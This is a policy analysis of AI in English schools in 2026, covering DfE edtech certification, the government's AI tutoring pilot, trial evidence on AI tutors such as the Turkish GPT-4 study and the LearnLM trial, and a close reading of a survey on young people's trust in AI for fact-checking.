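In September, MPs on the education committee heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI (Tes, *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). In November, Paul Waugh, an education minister, acknowledged that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe (Tes, *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister*, 2026).

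The UK Safer Internet Centre is concerned that schools already carry too much of the responsibility, and argues that they need more help, "not just more expectations". Certification would partly address this by moving some of the checking from schools to the DfE. But the Centre, which runs an accreditation scheme for filtering systems, warns that accreditation "is not a guarantee" and that schools must still test what they use. This would also apply to a DfE certificate, since a school can set up a safe product badly.

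Children's rights groups want rules that the government can enforce. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticises ministers for rejecting amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have introduced clear standards. At that point, ministers would only "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools. The November proposal also covers other kinds of edtech and includes the possibility of a legal requirement, though companies can still choose not to take part for now.

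These groups also object to harms that have little to do with AI. In February, researchers at a joint centre of 5Rights and the London School of Economics found public rankings, behaviour tracking and targeted advertising in products that UK schools use, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Social media style design is already in the classroom new research finds* (2026). The DfE's current standards would not apply to, for example, a spelling app that ranks children publicly but uses no generative AI. In *How do our EdTech Certification criteria emerge from our work*, Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong had earlier proposed ten certification criteria for all edtech that schools use for teaching, learning, administration and safeguarding.

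Waugh said the government was worried about products that use game-like features to increase screen time, and was working on a code of practice. The ICO has also committed to begin work on an edtech code, which the 5Rights Foundation welcomed in *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology*. These codes could cover products that never apply for a certificate, but their value will depend on whether regulators enforce them.

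In written evidence to MPs, the EDDS Institute argued that existing certification schemes rely heavily on documents supplied by companies, with little independent checking of how products behave. A company could submit an excellent policy on pupils in distress even if its chatbot fails to respond to signs of distress. The DfE could avoid this weakness in its own scheme by having assessors test each product through an ordinary school account, without warning the company, and repeat some tests after certification.

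## What is known about AI tutors

Some of the products that will have to meet these safety standards come from a separate government scheme, the AI Tutoring Tools Pioneers Programme. An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to explain material, ask questions and give feedback to one pupil at a time. Ministers hope AI tutors can give disadvantaged pupils some of the help that better-off families buy from private tutors. There is good evidence that human tutors help pupils learn, but the evidence on AI tutors is thinner and more mixed, and much of it comes from university students.

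### What the government is paying for

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), since abolished, chose eight companies in June 2026 to work with teachers to develop tools for English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. There were 53 bids, and each winner gets £300,000 before VAT for research that runs until 31 March 2027, according to The Next Web's *Medly AI raises $8m to put an AI tutor in front of every UK exam student*.

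Ministers publicised only the six companies based in the UK, so some reports give the total as six. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* lists them as Eedi, ElevenLabs, Learn Anything, Medly AI, Pearson and Zero Gravity. The other two were Google and Flint. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that Google left within weeks and PA Consulting replaced it. The government would not discuss the negotiations, but said it would be wrong to offer one supplier better terms than the others.

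Eedi and Medly already have tutoring products. Hundreds of UK secondary schools use Eedi's maths platform, which offers practice questions, hints and online chats with human tutors. Medly's product gives pupils practice that follows the curriculum and feedback on their answers. Pearson, the exam company, is working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. ElevenLabs is best known for AI-generated speech. The government does not appear to have said publicly what any of the companies is building for the scheme. Kenney noted that it was not even clear in July whether the tools would be chatbots.

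The contracts pay only for research, and the government would have to buy tutors for schools separately. DSIT's contract notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, describes existing AI tutors as "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base". The companies will own their prototypes, but the government will own a quality standard for AI tutors and share it with rival firms through an online reading room. The public should therefore get something from the scheme even if all the prototypes fail.

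The education researcher Ben Williamson has criticised the plan to move from prototypes to pilots and then to a national standard because, as Downes (2026) explains in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, he thinks it leaves out democratic debate about a contested technology. The plan also faces a practical problem, because developers and teachers can agree now that a tutor should give hints but cannot know whether its hints improve exam results until someone runs trials. The companies will report on their own tools' impact at the end of the pilot phase, so the independent tests planned through the EdTech Testbed Programme will matter more than those reports.

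### How many pupils, and by when

News reports differ on the scheme's target. Computer Weekly's *UK government seeks collaborators for AI tutoring tools for schools* gave it as up to 450,000 pupils by the end of 2026, and another Computer Weekly article described these pupils as children aged nine to 11.

In the January announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, ministers promised that AI tutoring tools would be available to schools by the end of 2027. They estimated that up to 450,000 pupils a year might benefit, counting those in Years 9 to 11 (roughly ages 13 to 16) who receive free school meals. The April call for bids aimed to make successful tools available nationally "from 2027". The plan for 2026 was only to test early versions.

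The figure of 450,000 is harder to confirm. By April the government had limited the tools to Years 9 and 10 without changing the number, and *AI Classroom Tutors* applies it to those two years alone. A year group in England's state schools has a little over 600,000 pupils, about a quarter of whom are eligible for free school meals. There are therefore roughly 450,000 eligible pupils in three year groups but only about 300,000 in two, so the January version is more plausible. Either way, the figure is the number of pupils who could use a tutor, not a forecast of how many will.

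### How an AI tutor differs from a chatbot

An ordinary chatbot can explain photosynthesis well to a 14-year-old who is revising it, but it will usually also write the pupil's homework answer if asked. It probably has no information about which exam course the pupil is taking or what the class covered in its last lesson.

An AI tutor should work from curriculum material, so that it explains what the course requires at the right level. The government is giving the Pioneers access to its AI Content Store, a library of educational resources, and is building a version of the national curriculum that software can read. A tutor should also offer a hint and ask for an attempt before it reveals an answer, as the DfE's safety standards require.

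The other two differences depend on information about the pupil. A tutor that keeps a record of progress can return to a mistake the pupil made last week. It can also report to the teacher that, for example, nine pupils in the class think plants get their food from the soil. The DfE and the government's AI unit are working out how to let such records move between different companies' products.

None of this requires a special language model, because a company can turn a general model into a tutor by adding instructions, teaching materials and a store of pupil data. Some general chatbots now have study modes that guide a student towards an answer, as a tutor would. They are less likely to provide reports to teachers, because those depend on a connection to the school.

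### Where the five months come from

In January the government said that one-to-one tutoring can accelerate a pupil's learning by "around five months". By April it was saying "up to 5 months", which changed the figure from an average to a maximum.

The figure comes from EEF research, as Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*. It is an average from studies of tuition by "a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult", not by software. The EEF found that tuition worked best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. The full ten weeks would total 15 to 25 hours. Becky Francis, the EEF's chief executive, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

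Whether the figure applies to software depends partly on why tutoring works. A human tutor notices misunderstandings and corrects them immediately, and a good AI tutor may be able to do the same. But pupils also learn more because they spend extra hours on the subject, and many turn up because a tutor is waiting for them. Pupils may never open an AI tutor, even if it is available every evening.

Two kinds of trial could justify applying the figure of five months' extra progress from human tutoring to an AI tutor. One would compare pupils who have the AI tutor with similar pupils who have only their usual lessons and revision, then test both groups without the tool. The other would compare the AI tutor directly with human tutors whose pupils are known to make about that much extra progress. Either trial should include disadvantaged pupils and record how much they use the tool by choice.

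*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes randomised trials close to the first kind. In an independent evaluation, researchers compared Medly with pupils' own revision for GCSE science and looked separately at disadvantaged pupils. This is a sensible comparison for a homework tool, although a product could be more effective than unaided revision but much less effective than a human tutor.

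Results for older tutoring products are another reason for caution. The EEF found that Maths-Whizz, a tutoring program that adapts to each pupil, added one month of progress. Pupils in its trial of Affordable Maths Tuition, which provided human tutors online, made no extra progress, so even human tutoring doesn't always add five months. The EEF also considers edtech's effect on disadvantaged pupils smaller and less certain than its effect on others, although Maths-Whizz may have helped them more. A tutor that mainly helped pupils who were already doing well would widen the gap that ministers want to close.

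### The Turkish experiment

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, measuring how well they did maths with AI and after losing access to it. One group practised with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot. Another used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions. A third had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without help.

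Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the third group during practice but 17% worse in the exam, according to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Pupils with the guarded tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the exam effects as −0.19 standard deviations for the chatbot and −0.01 for the guarded tutor.

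The unaided exam is a better guide to learning than the practice scores, which measured the pupil and the software together. Because the software was good at maths, a company with only the practice scores could have advertised both versions as great successes.

The safeguards removed the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns that this is not evidence that the guarded tutor improved learning. The experiment supports the DfE's rule that hints should come before answers, but not the hope that a tutor which follows the rule will raise attainment. The experiment was short and used a model from 2023, so a better tutor might do more over a full year.

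### The LearnLM trial in UK schools

The trial closest to the government's plan took place in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. Google and Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10, and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

Whenever a pupil got the first question in a maths unit wrong, Eedi's platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned some pupils to receive a written hint about their mistake. The others had an online chat, and chance decided each time whether it was with a human tutor or with LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it. The table gives the share of pupils who then answered correctly:

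| Type of help | Same question, second try | At least one question on the same topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. The evidence for its ten-point lead over the written hints is much stronger.

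These results cannot be converted into months of progress. Every group received some help, so the trial did not compare LearnLM with ordinary lessons, and the last measure was a single multiple-choice question. A pupil could chat with LearnLM one day and a human the next, which makes their effects harder to separate. Google and Eedi had a commercial interest in the outcome, and both won Pioneers contracts a year later.

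The trial's biggest limitation for the government's purposes is that LearnLM was always supervised. The tutors approved 74.4% of its 3,617 messages unchanged. When they later reviewed their edits, they found no harmful content and only five factual errors. But 44.3% of the edits, affecting about one in nine of all messages, concerned pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood the point or run out of patience. Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent those messages, and the trial could not measure how many pupils would have given up.

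### Experiments from 2026

Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary chatbots can help students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half the rooms, chosen at random, were allowed to use AI, and the rest were not. Everyone then took a test without AI, and a week later took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

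Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and their unaided essays were better by 0.24 standard deviations. They had spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching for information. They most often used ChatGPT to ask for explanations.

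The gains faded among students who mainly had AI write the essay for them. This fits the Turkish result, but the evidence is weak. Only about 70% of the AI group used AI, and only 9% of those users, or roughly seven people, used it this way. These students also chose how to use the tool, so they may have differed from the others in motivation.

The study's fixed time limit may help to explain why the undergraduates did better than the Turkish pupils. Undergraduates who spent less time writing in the laboratory could use the rest to read about gene editing, whereas a 14-year-old who finishes homework early can stop working. The undergraduates were also older, and their pay depended on how well they did.

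*Faster Completion, Less Learning* examines what happens when students control their own time, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. The study was not a randomised trial, and relied instead on differences in how easily maths problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students work under supervision. The researchers concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study also cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI help improved people's immediate performance in maths and reading but made them less persistent and less successful once it was gone.

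Reviews that pool many studies mostly report that generative AI improves learning. The EEF summarises several in its tender document, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026). But in one review of 68 studies, 80% came from higher education, and the review found that much of the research was poorly designed and did not measure long-term effects. Many studies also tested students straight after a short period of use, or on tasks close to what the product was built for. A positive average from such studies is weak evidence of how AI would affect results in a GCSE exam taken months later.

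Together, the experiments suggest that AI helps students learn when it explains and they still do the work, but can harm learning when it does the work for them. None shows that an unsupervised AI tutor improves the results of pupils in England over a school year.

### Cognitive offloading and the EEF's £2.5 million fund

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, is not always bad for learning, though the DfE's safety standards try to limit it. A pupil who uses a calculator in a physics lesson has more attention left for the physics, but one who uses it while learning multiplication doesn't practise multiplying. The difficulty with AI is that one tool can take over recall, planning, reasoning and drafting at once, including whichever of these the lesson is meant to teach.

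The EEF opened a fund of up to £2.5 million in June 2026 to find out when offloading helps and when it harms. It announced the fund in *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. It plans to support up to four projects with pupils aged 13 to 15, and expects the first findings in 2027. If it spends the full amount on four projects, they will get an average of £625,000 each, more than the average for a Stage 2 trial in the Testbed Programme.

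The EEF wants studies that can establish cause and effect, and is unlikely to fund projects that only describe how pupils use AI. Researchers must also look for longer-term effects, because a tool could raise scores at first but weaken knowledge months later. This will be difficult because pupils in a comparison group may soon start using AI themselves. In a 2025 National Literacy Trust survey, two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds said they used AI to support their literacy and learning. The EEF accepts that follow-up studies will have to be imperfect. Under its timetable, projects were due to start in November 2026.

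The EEF asked for studies of general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and plans to cover AI tutors in other work, so the fund will not test the Pioneers' products. The findings should still help in judging the tutors, because many pupils who don't have an AI tutor will use a free chatbot. If chatbots damage learning, even a tutor that only avoids harm would be an improvement for those pupils, but if chatbots help, a tutor will have to do better than them to justify its cost.

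### The tutors' objection

The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, wants the DfE to consult it before expanding the scheme. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, said there was "no guarantee that an educator will be in the loop" when a child uses the tools, as Kenney reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Morris argued that involving teachers in designing a product is different from involving one in the learning. John Nichols, the association's president, added that one classroom teacher could not closely check every exchange, and that a child might tell the AI about abuse or another danger. The association is also uneasy about aiming the tools at disadvantaged pupils, and wants smaller tests before a national launch.

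The DfE says AI tutors will complement teachers and that schools will test them under teacher supervision. Susan Acland-Hood, its most senior official, told MPs that human connection "remains spectacularly important". She said the tools were meant for work outside the classroom, such as homework, and that early evidence on good AI tutors was promising. She added that the department would evaluate them carefully and that "if it does not work, we will not do it".

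The private tutors' objection is a good one, even though they have a commercial reason to worry about free competition. In the LearnLM trial, a person approved every message, which a teacher could not do for a whole class. If 30 pupils each received one message a minute for 20 minutes, checking all 600 at five seconds each would take 50 minutes. Acland-Hood's answer also does not cover homework, because a teacher who supervises a test in school will not be there when a pupil works at home. Results from supervised classrooms may therefore make the tools look safer and more effective than they would be at home.

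The DfE has partly met the demand for smaller tests, since the companies are starting with a few partner schools. For supervision, one tutor could oversee several AI conversations, a middle option between a teacher who reads everything and nobody reading anything. This would cost more than software alone but less than one-to-one tuition. In the LearnLM trial, 82.4% of the tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once as the system's most useful feature. The government could randomly assign pupils to supervised and unsupervised versions of the same tool to find out how much the human adds.

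## What the survey of young people asked and found

Public First surveyed more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 in England in August 2026 for Seldon and Bunting's report, *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever*. The survey provides one measure of how far young people trust what AI tells them, which matters because a pupil who asks a free chatbot a question at home has no tutor to check the reply.

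Sky News wrote that "nearly half" trust AI over a human to check a fact. The precise figure, 47%, appears in BriefTea's *47% of England's youth trust AI more than humans for facts*, a digest of a story by the radio station LBC. Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026), an article on a school jobs site, gives the other main results:

| Result | Share | What it leaves open |
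|---|---|---|
| Trust AI over a human to check a fact | 47% | Who the human is, and which other answers people could choose |
| Have used an AI tool | 87% | How often, and for what |
| Agree that they are better at using AI than their teachers | 38% | Whether they really are |
| Believe schools and universities are preparing them "very well" for a future with AI | 9% | How many chose a milder positive answer |
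| Believe schools and universities are responsible for teaching them to use AI tools | About two-thirds | What they want to learn |

### Use, skill and preparation

The 87% includes everyone who has ever tried an AI tool, even once. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a much lower figure for current use. The polling firm Survation questioned 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK in July and found that 60% currently use generative AI, while 51% have used it for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023.

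Most of the gap between 87% and 60% probably comes from the difference between having used AI and currently using it. UCAS, the university admissions service, also counted people who had used AI tools and services, and found 88%. Age does not explain the gap, because Public First found its highest rate of use, 90%, among 13- and 14-year-olds.

The 38% who think they are better with AI than their teachers were rating themselves, and Public First would have needed to test them to know whether they were right. Some may have been thinking of teachers they no longer have. Respondents aged 22 to 24 would normally have left school by the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They could compare themselves with university lecturers or guess how their old teachers would cope, but they have no experience of how schools handle chatbots now.

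The 9% are the young people who believe the education system is preparing them *very* well for a world with AI. Tes' *AI-savvy students may not see school as 'legitimate use' of time* (2026) made the result sound worse by reporting that fewer than one in ten believe the system is preparing them. The figure would still be 9% if another 45% had chosen "fairly well", even though a majority would then have given a positive answer.

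In the Survation poll, 56% of teenagers said their school was preparing them well for the future of work, and 32% said badly. Work is a broader subject than AI, so a teenager could reasonably be happy with how their school prepares them for work but unhappy with what it teaches about AI. A closer comparison is the King's College London study reported in Educate Magazine's *Only one in five say education prepares young people for AI future*. According to King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling firm Opinium carried out the study in April with separate samples of the general public, young people, university students and employers. One in five is still low, which gives some support to Seldon and Bunting's view that education is not keeping up. But readers will overestimate the problem if they assume that everyone outside the 9% is dissatisfied.

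The finding that two-thirds want schools and universities to teach AI use is easier to accept, because other research suggests that pupils are confused about the rules. Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026) describes a study of almost 4,000 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18. Only 44% thought having AI complete all of their homework was cheating, while almost one in five thought even asking it for homework tips was. Pupils in the same class could therefore disagree about what their teacher allows.

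### What the 47% depends on

Press coverage of the survey does not include the exact question behind the 47%, the answers people could choose from, or the share who chose a human or neither. BriefTea noted that young men were more likely than others to trust AI, but gave no figures by sex. The coverage also has no breakdown by age.

These details could change what the result means. The table below shows three ways in which Public First might have asked the question. Only the 47% is real, and the other percentages are invented:

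| Possible format | AI | A human | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which do you trust more?" with two options | 47% | 53% | None |
| The same question, with "both equally" and "don't know" | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| "I trust AI more than a human to check a fact", with agree, disagree or neither | 47% agree | 20% disagree | 33% |

In the first case, most young people prefer a human, which could have been the headline. In the second, AI is almost twice as popular as a human. In the third, the 47% might be too high because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The 20% who disagreed might also include people who trust AI and humans equally, so that figure would not measure trust in humans.

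A survey that forces people to choose can also hide what they would do. In an American poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. It found that 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted AI alone. If the poll had offered only the last two options, the 81% would have had to pick one, and people would have seemed divided between those who trust AI and those who don't. Checking a fact is less serious than reading a scan, but a young person can just as easily use both sources, by asking a chatbot and then a parent.

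The word "human" is also vague. A 12-year-old might imagine a science teacher, an older brother or a stranger on TikTok, and could sensibly trust a chatbot more than one of them and less than another. Sarah (2026), in *CAISE Notes — Issue #21*, a newsletter from a research project on children and AI, wrote that a child who trusts a chatbot over a teacher or parent has made a judgement about whose authority counts. That is true, but the 47% does not show how many such children there are, because nothing in the coverage suggests that the question mentioned teachers or parents. The newsletter also points out that "AI" is vague. It could mean ChatGPT, the summary at the top of search results, or a homework tool that a school has chosen.

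The question's wording is worth checking before anyone relies on the 47% figure. Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, which requires members to disclose the wording and data tables of polls that become public.

### The margin of error and what it leaves out

If Public First had picked 4,000 young people completely at random, the usual 95% margin of error for the 47% would be:

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 4,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

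The true figure would then probably lie between 45.5% and 48.5%, a range narrow enough to support "nearly half".

The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. If half the respondents were male, it would be about 2.2 points for young men, and a gap between the sexes would need to be about three points to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. The finding about young men may well be right, but readers can't tell how large the gap is without the figures.

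The peak in AI use, 90% at ages 13 and 14, is less convincing. If Public First divided its respondents into seven two-year age bands of about 570 people each, and true AI use was 87% in every band, chance alone would put the highest band at about 89% on average. The peak is therefore weak evidence that 13- and 14-year-olds use AI more than the other age groups.

The formula covers only chance variation in a random sample. Verian (2026), a research company, came close to such a sample in a UK poll on AI by selecting people at random from a panel. It then corrected for differences in people's chances of selection and for the kinds of people who did not reply, but acknowledged that the sample for its short, web-only poll was slightly less representative than its full method would have produced.

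It is not clear from the coverage how Public First recruited its respondents in August. For an earlier report, *New Polling for The King's Trust*, the firm ran an anonymous online survey of 2,005 people aged 16 to 25 in 2025. It weighted the results, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matched the population by age, gender, region and education. If it used an online panel again, many respondents will have been people who sign up to take surveys online. They may be keener on technology than other people of the same age, gender and region, and weighting would not correct for that.

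A modest bias of this kind could easily exceed the margin of error. Suppose 55% of frequent AI users trust AI over a human, but only 25% of other young people do. If 73% of the sample were frequent users, the survey would find that 47% trust AI over a human. If the real share of frequent users were 60%, the true figure would be 43%. Surveying 40,000 people in the same way would shrink the margin of error to half a point but leave the four-point bias unchanged.

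Children are harder to reach than adults because British research firms normally need permission from a parent or another responsible adult to survey anyone under 16. The firms often find children through parents who already belong to a panel. Some parents will refuse, and others may sit beside the child. An 11-year-old whose mother can see the screen might hesitate to say that a chatbot is more reliable than a human. The survey took place in August, when schools in England are closed, so Public First probably did not recruit pupils in classrooms. The firm does have experience with this age group. *Public First Polling for the Inquiry into White Working Class Educational Outcomes* (Wride, 2025) reported a poll of 2,007 people aged 9 to 18.

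Even if bias shifted the result by a few points, a large minority of young people would still prefer AI for checking facts. But a small rise or fall in a future survey should not count as a trend unless Public First asks the same question and recruits people in the same way.

### What other surveys found about trust

Other surveys suggest that people's trust in AI depends a lot on the task. In a 2026 news survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 56% of adults said they trusted news written by AI less than news written by a human. This is compatible with Public First's result, because adults are likely to be warier of AI than teenagers, and someone may dislike news written by AI but still ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true.

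In 2025, the BBC asked a question closer to fact-checking. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The second figure is close to 47%, but people could give this answer without trusting AI more than a person.

Far fewer people choose AI when they have a longer list of options. For its *Digital News Report 2025*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked adults in dozens of countries where they would go to check something in the news that they suspected was false. Although people could name more than one source, only about one in ten chose an AI chatbot, while 38% chose a news source they trusted. The respondents were older than Public First's, and chatbots have become more popular since. But news sources are also the work of humans, and many young people who prefer AI to "a human" might prefer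 a news website to either.

The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, got a more favourable result for AI when it surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. It also reports that 73% knew AI can give inaccurate information. The two groups add up to 129%, so at least 29% must have trusted AI tools while knowing this. Many of Public First's 47% may hold the same two views.

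Seldon and Bunting explain their result by arguing that young people trust AI because education has lacked a robust human response to it. But most people in the regulator's age range finished school before ChatGPT existed, and more than half of the investors trust AI tools anyway. Schools might still make a difference, but a single survey cannot show that they caused the trust. Researchers would need to compare pupils who had been taught about AI's errors with similar pupils who had not.

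The figure can be much lower when people are asked about their behaviour and the human alternative is specified. In a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, King's College London found that 15% had used an AI chatbot instead of a medical professional. This is a stricter test than a general preference because it requires action and the alternative is a trained expert. The 15% includes people who could not get an appointment, so some may have trusted the doctor more.

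*Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses American research by the Knight Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos, in which 48% of high-school-age chatbot users said they felt more free to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. The title describes this as trust, but feeling free to speak is different. A teenager might tell a chatbot about an embarrassing problem because it will not tell anyone they know, and still doubt its advice.

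Heavy use of AI and doubts about it are both common among teenagers. In the Survation poll, 28% of teenagers were worried about AI and 39% thought AI tools should be banned for under-16s.

### Whether the trust is warranted

Whether it is sensible to trust AI over a human depends on how often each is wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well AI answers questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death.

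For someone checking a fact, the 20% of answers with serious errors matters more than the widely reported 45%, which includes correct answers that credited the wrong source. Even 20% is a lot. But news is a hard test, because the facts change and an assistant may rely on old information. Broadcasters also compete with AI companies for audiences, and their journalists knew they were judging AI. Nobody asked teachers or parents the same questions, so the study cannot show whether a human would have done better.

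Accuracy is much higher in some school subjects. In the LearnLM trial, the tutors found a factual error in only about one in 700 of the model's maths messages. A pupil who learns to trust AI in maths may wrongly expect it to be as reliable on recent news.

Assistants used to check facts can also repeat falsehoods they should correct. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, mainly because they had stopped refusing to answer. Rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% to 57%. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitated people trying to produce misinformation, so a pupil asking an honest question should get better answers.

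These results come from models that were already old when Public First ran its survey. In the BBC's part of the news test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers using web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an earlier model. Young people in August 2026 had access to even better models, so the 20% probably overstates how often AI would mislead them.

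Humans make many mistakes too. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues gave 3,446 American high-school students internet access and asked them to judge a set of online claims. One was a video that supposedly showed voter fraud in the United States but was filmed in Russia. About half the students thought it was strong evidence of fraud, and only three found out where it came from. It may be reasonable for a pupil to prefer a good chatbot to a classmate for checking such a video.

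In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks from either ChatGPT or humans. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, while the human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. The model is now several generations old, but the experiment shows that an accurate checker can still mislead people if it handles uncertainty badly.

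On this evidence, the 47% result is not dangerous in itself, although Seldon and Bunting call it "a very dangerous place". It is sensible to prefer AI to an average acquaintance for many settled facts, but harder to justify preferring it to a subject teacher, or to a reliable news source on a recent event. The greater danger is that young people accept answers from any source without checking them.

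The evidence on whether people check AI output is mixed. UCAS found that 73% of its respondents recognised misinformation from AI, and reported that their next step was to check official sources. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* describes less encouraging results from the King's College London study of AI and work, which included 1,000 university students. Reeves (2026) noted in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it provides. All of these figures are self-reported, and people probably check less often than they claim.

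Asking both AI and a human is often better than choosing between them. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 10% of a pupil's questions and a friend is wrong on 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 2%. When only one is wrong, the disagreement will usually warn the pupil to look further. This works only if the friend answers independently. If the friend asks the same chatbot, the pupil will get the same mistake twice and feel more confident about it.

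## Whether schools should adopt AI before the trials report

Seldon and Bunting use their survey to argue that England's schools should adopt AI now, years before results are due from the Testbed Programme's largest trials. They say young people already use AI while schools "behave as if AI were a temporary contaminant to be fenced off". They warn that if this continues, pupils may stop seeing school as a "legitimate use of their time" and parents will start to question what it requires of their children. Seldon said the government "cannot afford to wait for perfect certainty before we act", according to a Sky News story republished by Black Country Radio.

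They also expect large benefits for disadvantaged pupils, pupils with SEND and independent-minded learners. They accept that AI carries risks, but think waiting is the greater risk. Greensheets lists the risks they accept, which include cognitive offloading, misuse of personal data, cheating, unequal access and a loss of humanity in learning.

Seldon is a former headmaster of Wellington College, a private school, and has promoted AI in education for years. According to CENTURY's *Ethical AI for education report launched*, he co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education in 2018 with the academic Rose Luckin and Priya Lakhani, the head of an edtech company. *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) describes Bunting as a former Goldman Sachs partner and a founding partner of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital. Public First ran the survey and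 published the report, but the press coverage does not make clear who paid for it. Readers should know who did, because technology investors can gain when schools buy more technology, although the report's argument could still be right.

### The ten-point plan

The press described five of the ten proposals. None appears to have become government policy by early December 2026:

| Proposal | What Seldon and Bunting want | Closest development so far |
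|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's speech | A "landmark speech" on AI in education by the end of 2026 | None apparent |
| Rapid response unit | A temporary unit inside the DfE by 1 November, run by an outside expert | The DfE's taskforce on AI safety and teaching |
| Champion schools | A network of 100 schools and colleges | The 1,000 or more planned for the Testbed Programme |
| Ofsted, the schools inspectorate | Lower judgements for schools that are not implementing an effective AI strategy | None apparent |
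| Two-lane assessment | A few supervised exams, and continuous AI-supported evaluation for everything else | Plans by Ofqual, the exams regulator, to scrutinise coursework more closely |

The rapid response unit would take over responsibility for AI in education from the rest of the DfE. Ministers had 40 days from the report's publication to appoint an expert and move staff, which was unrealistic. The DfE had also just awarded the main testing contract, and a change of management could have delayed the trials. A unit with a narrower job, such as getting results to schools within weeks of a trial's end, would be more useful.

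The Ofsted proposal could do the most damage to testing. Only 2% of schools in England have a formal AI strategy, according to *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* (Hale, 2026). Many of the other 98% might buy a product quickly to have something to show an inspector. Schools in a trial's comparison group would be in an even worse position, because they would have agreed not to use the product. Ofsted could avoid both problems by accepting a decision to wait as a strategy, provided the school had thought about pupils' use of AI and set clear rules. But that policy would be much milder than what Seldon and Bunting seem to want.

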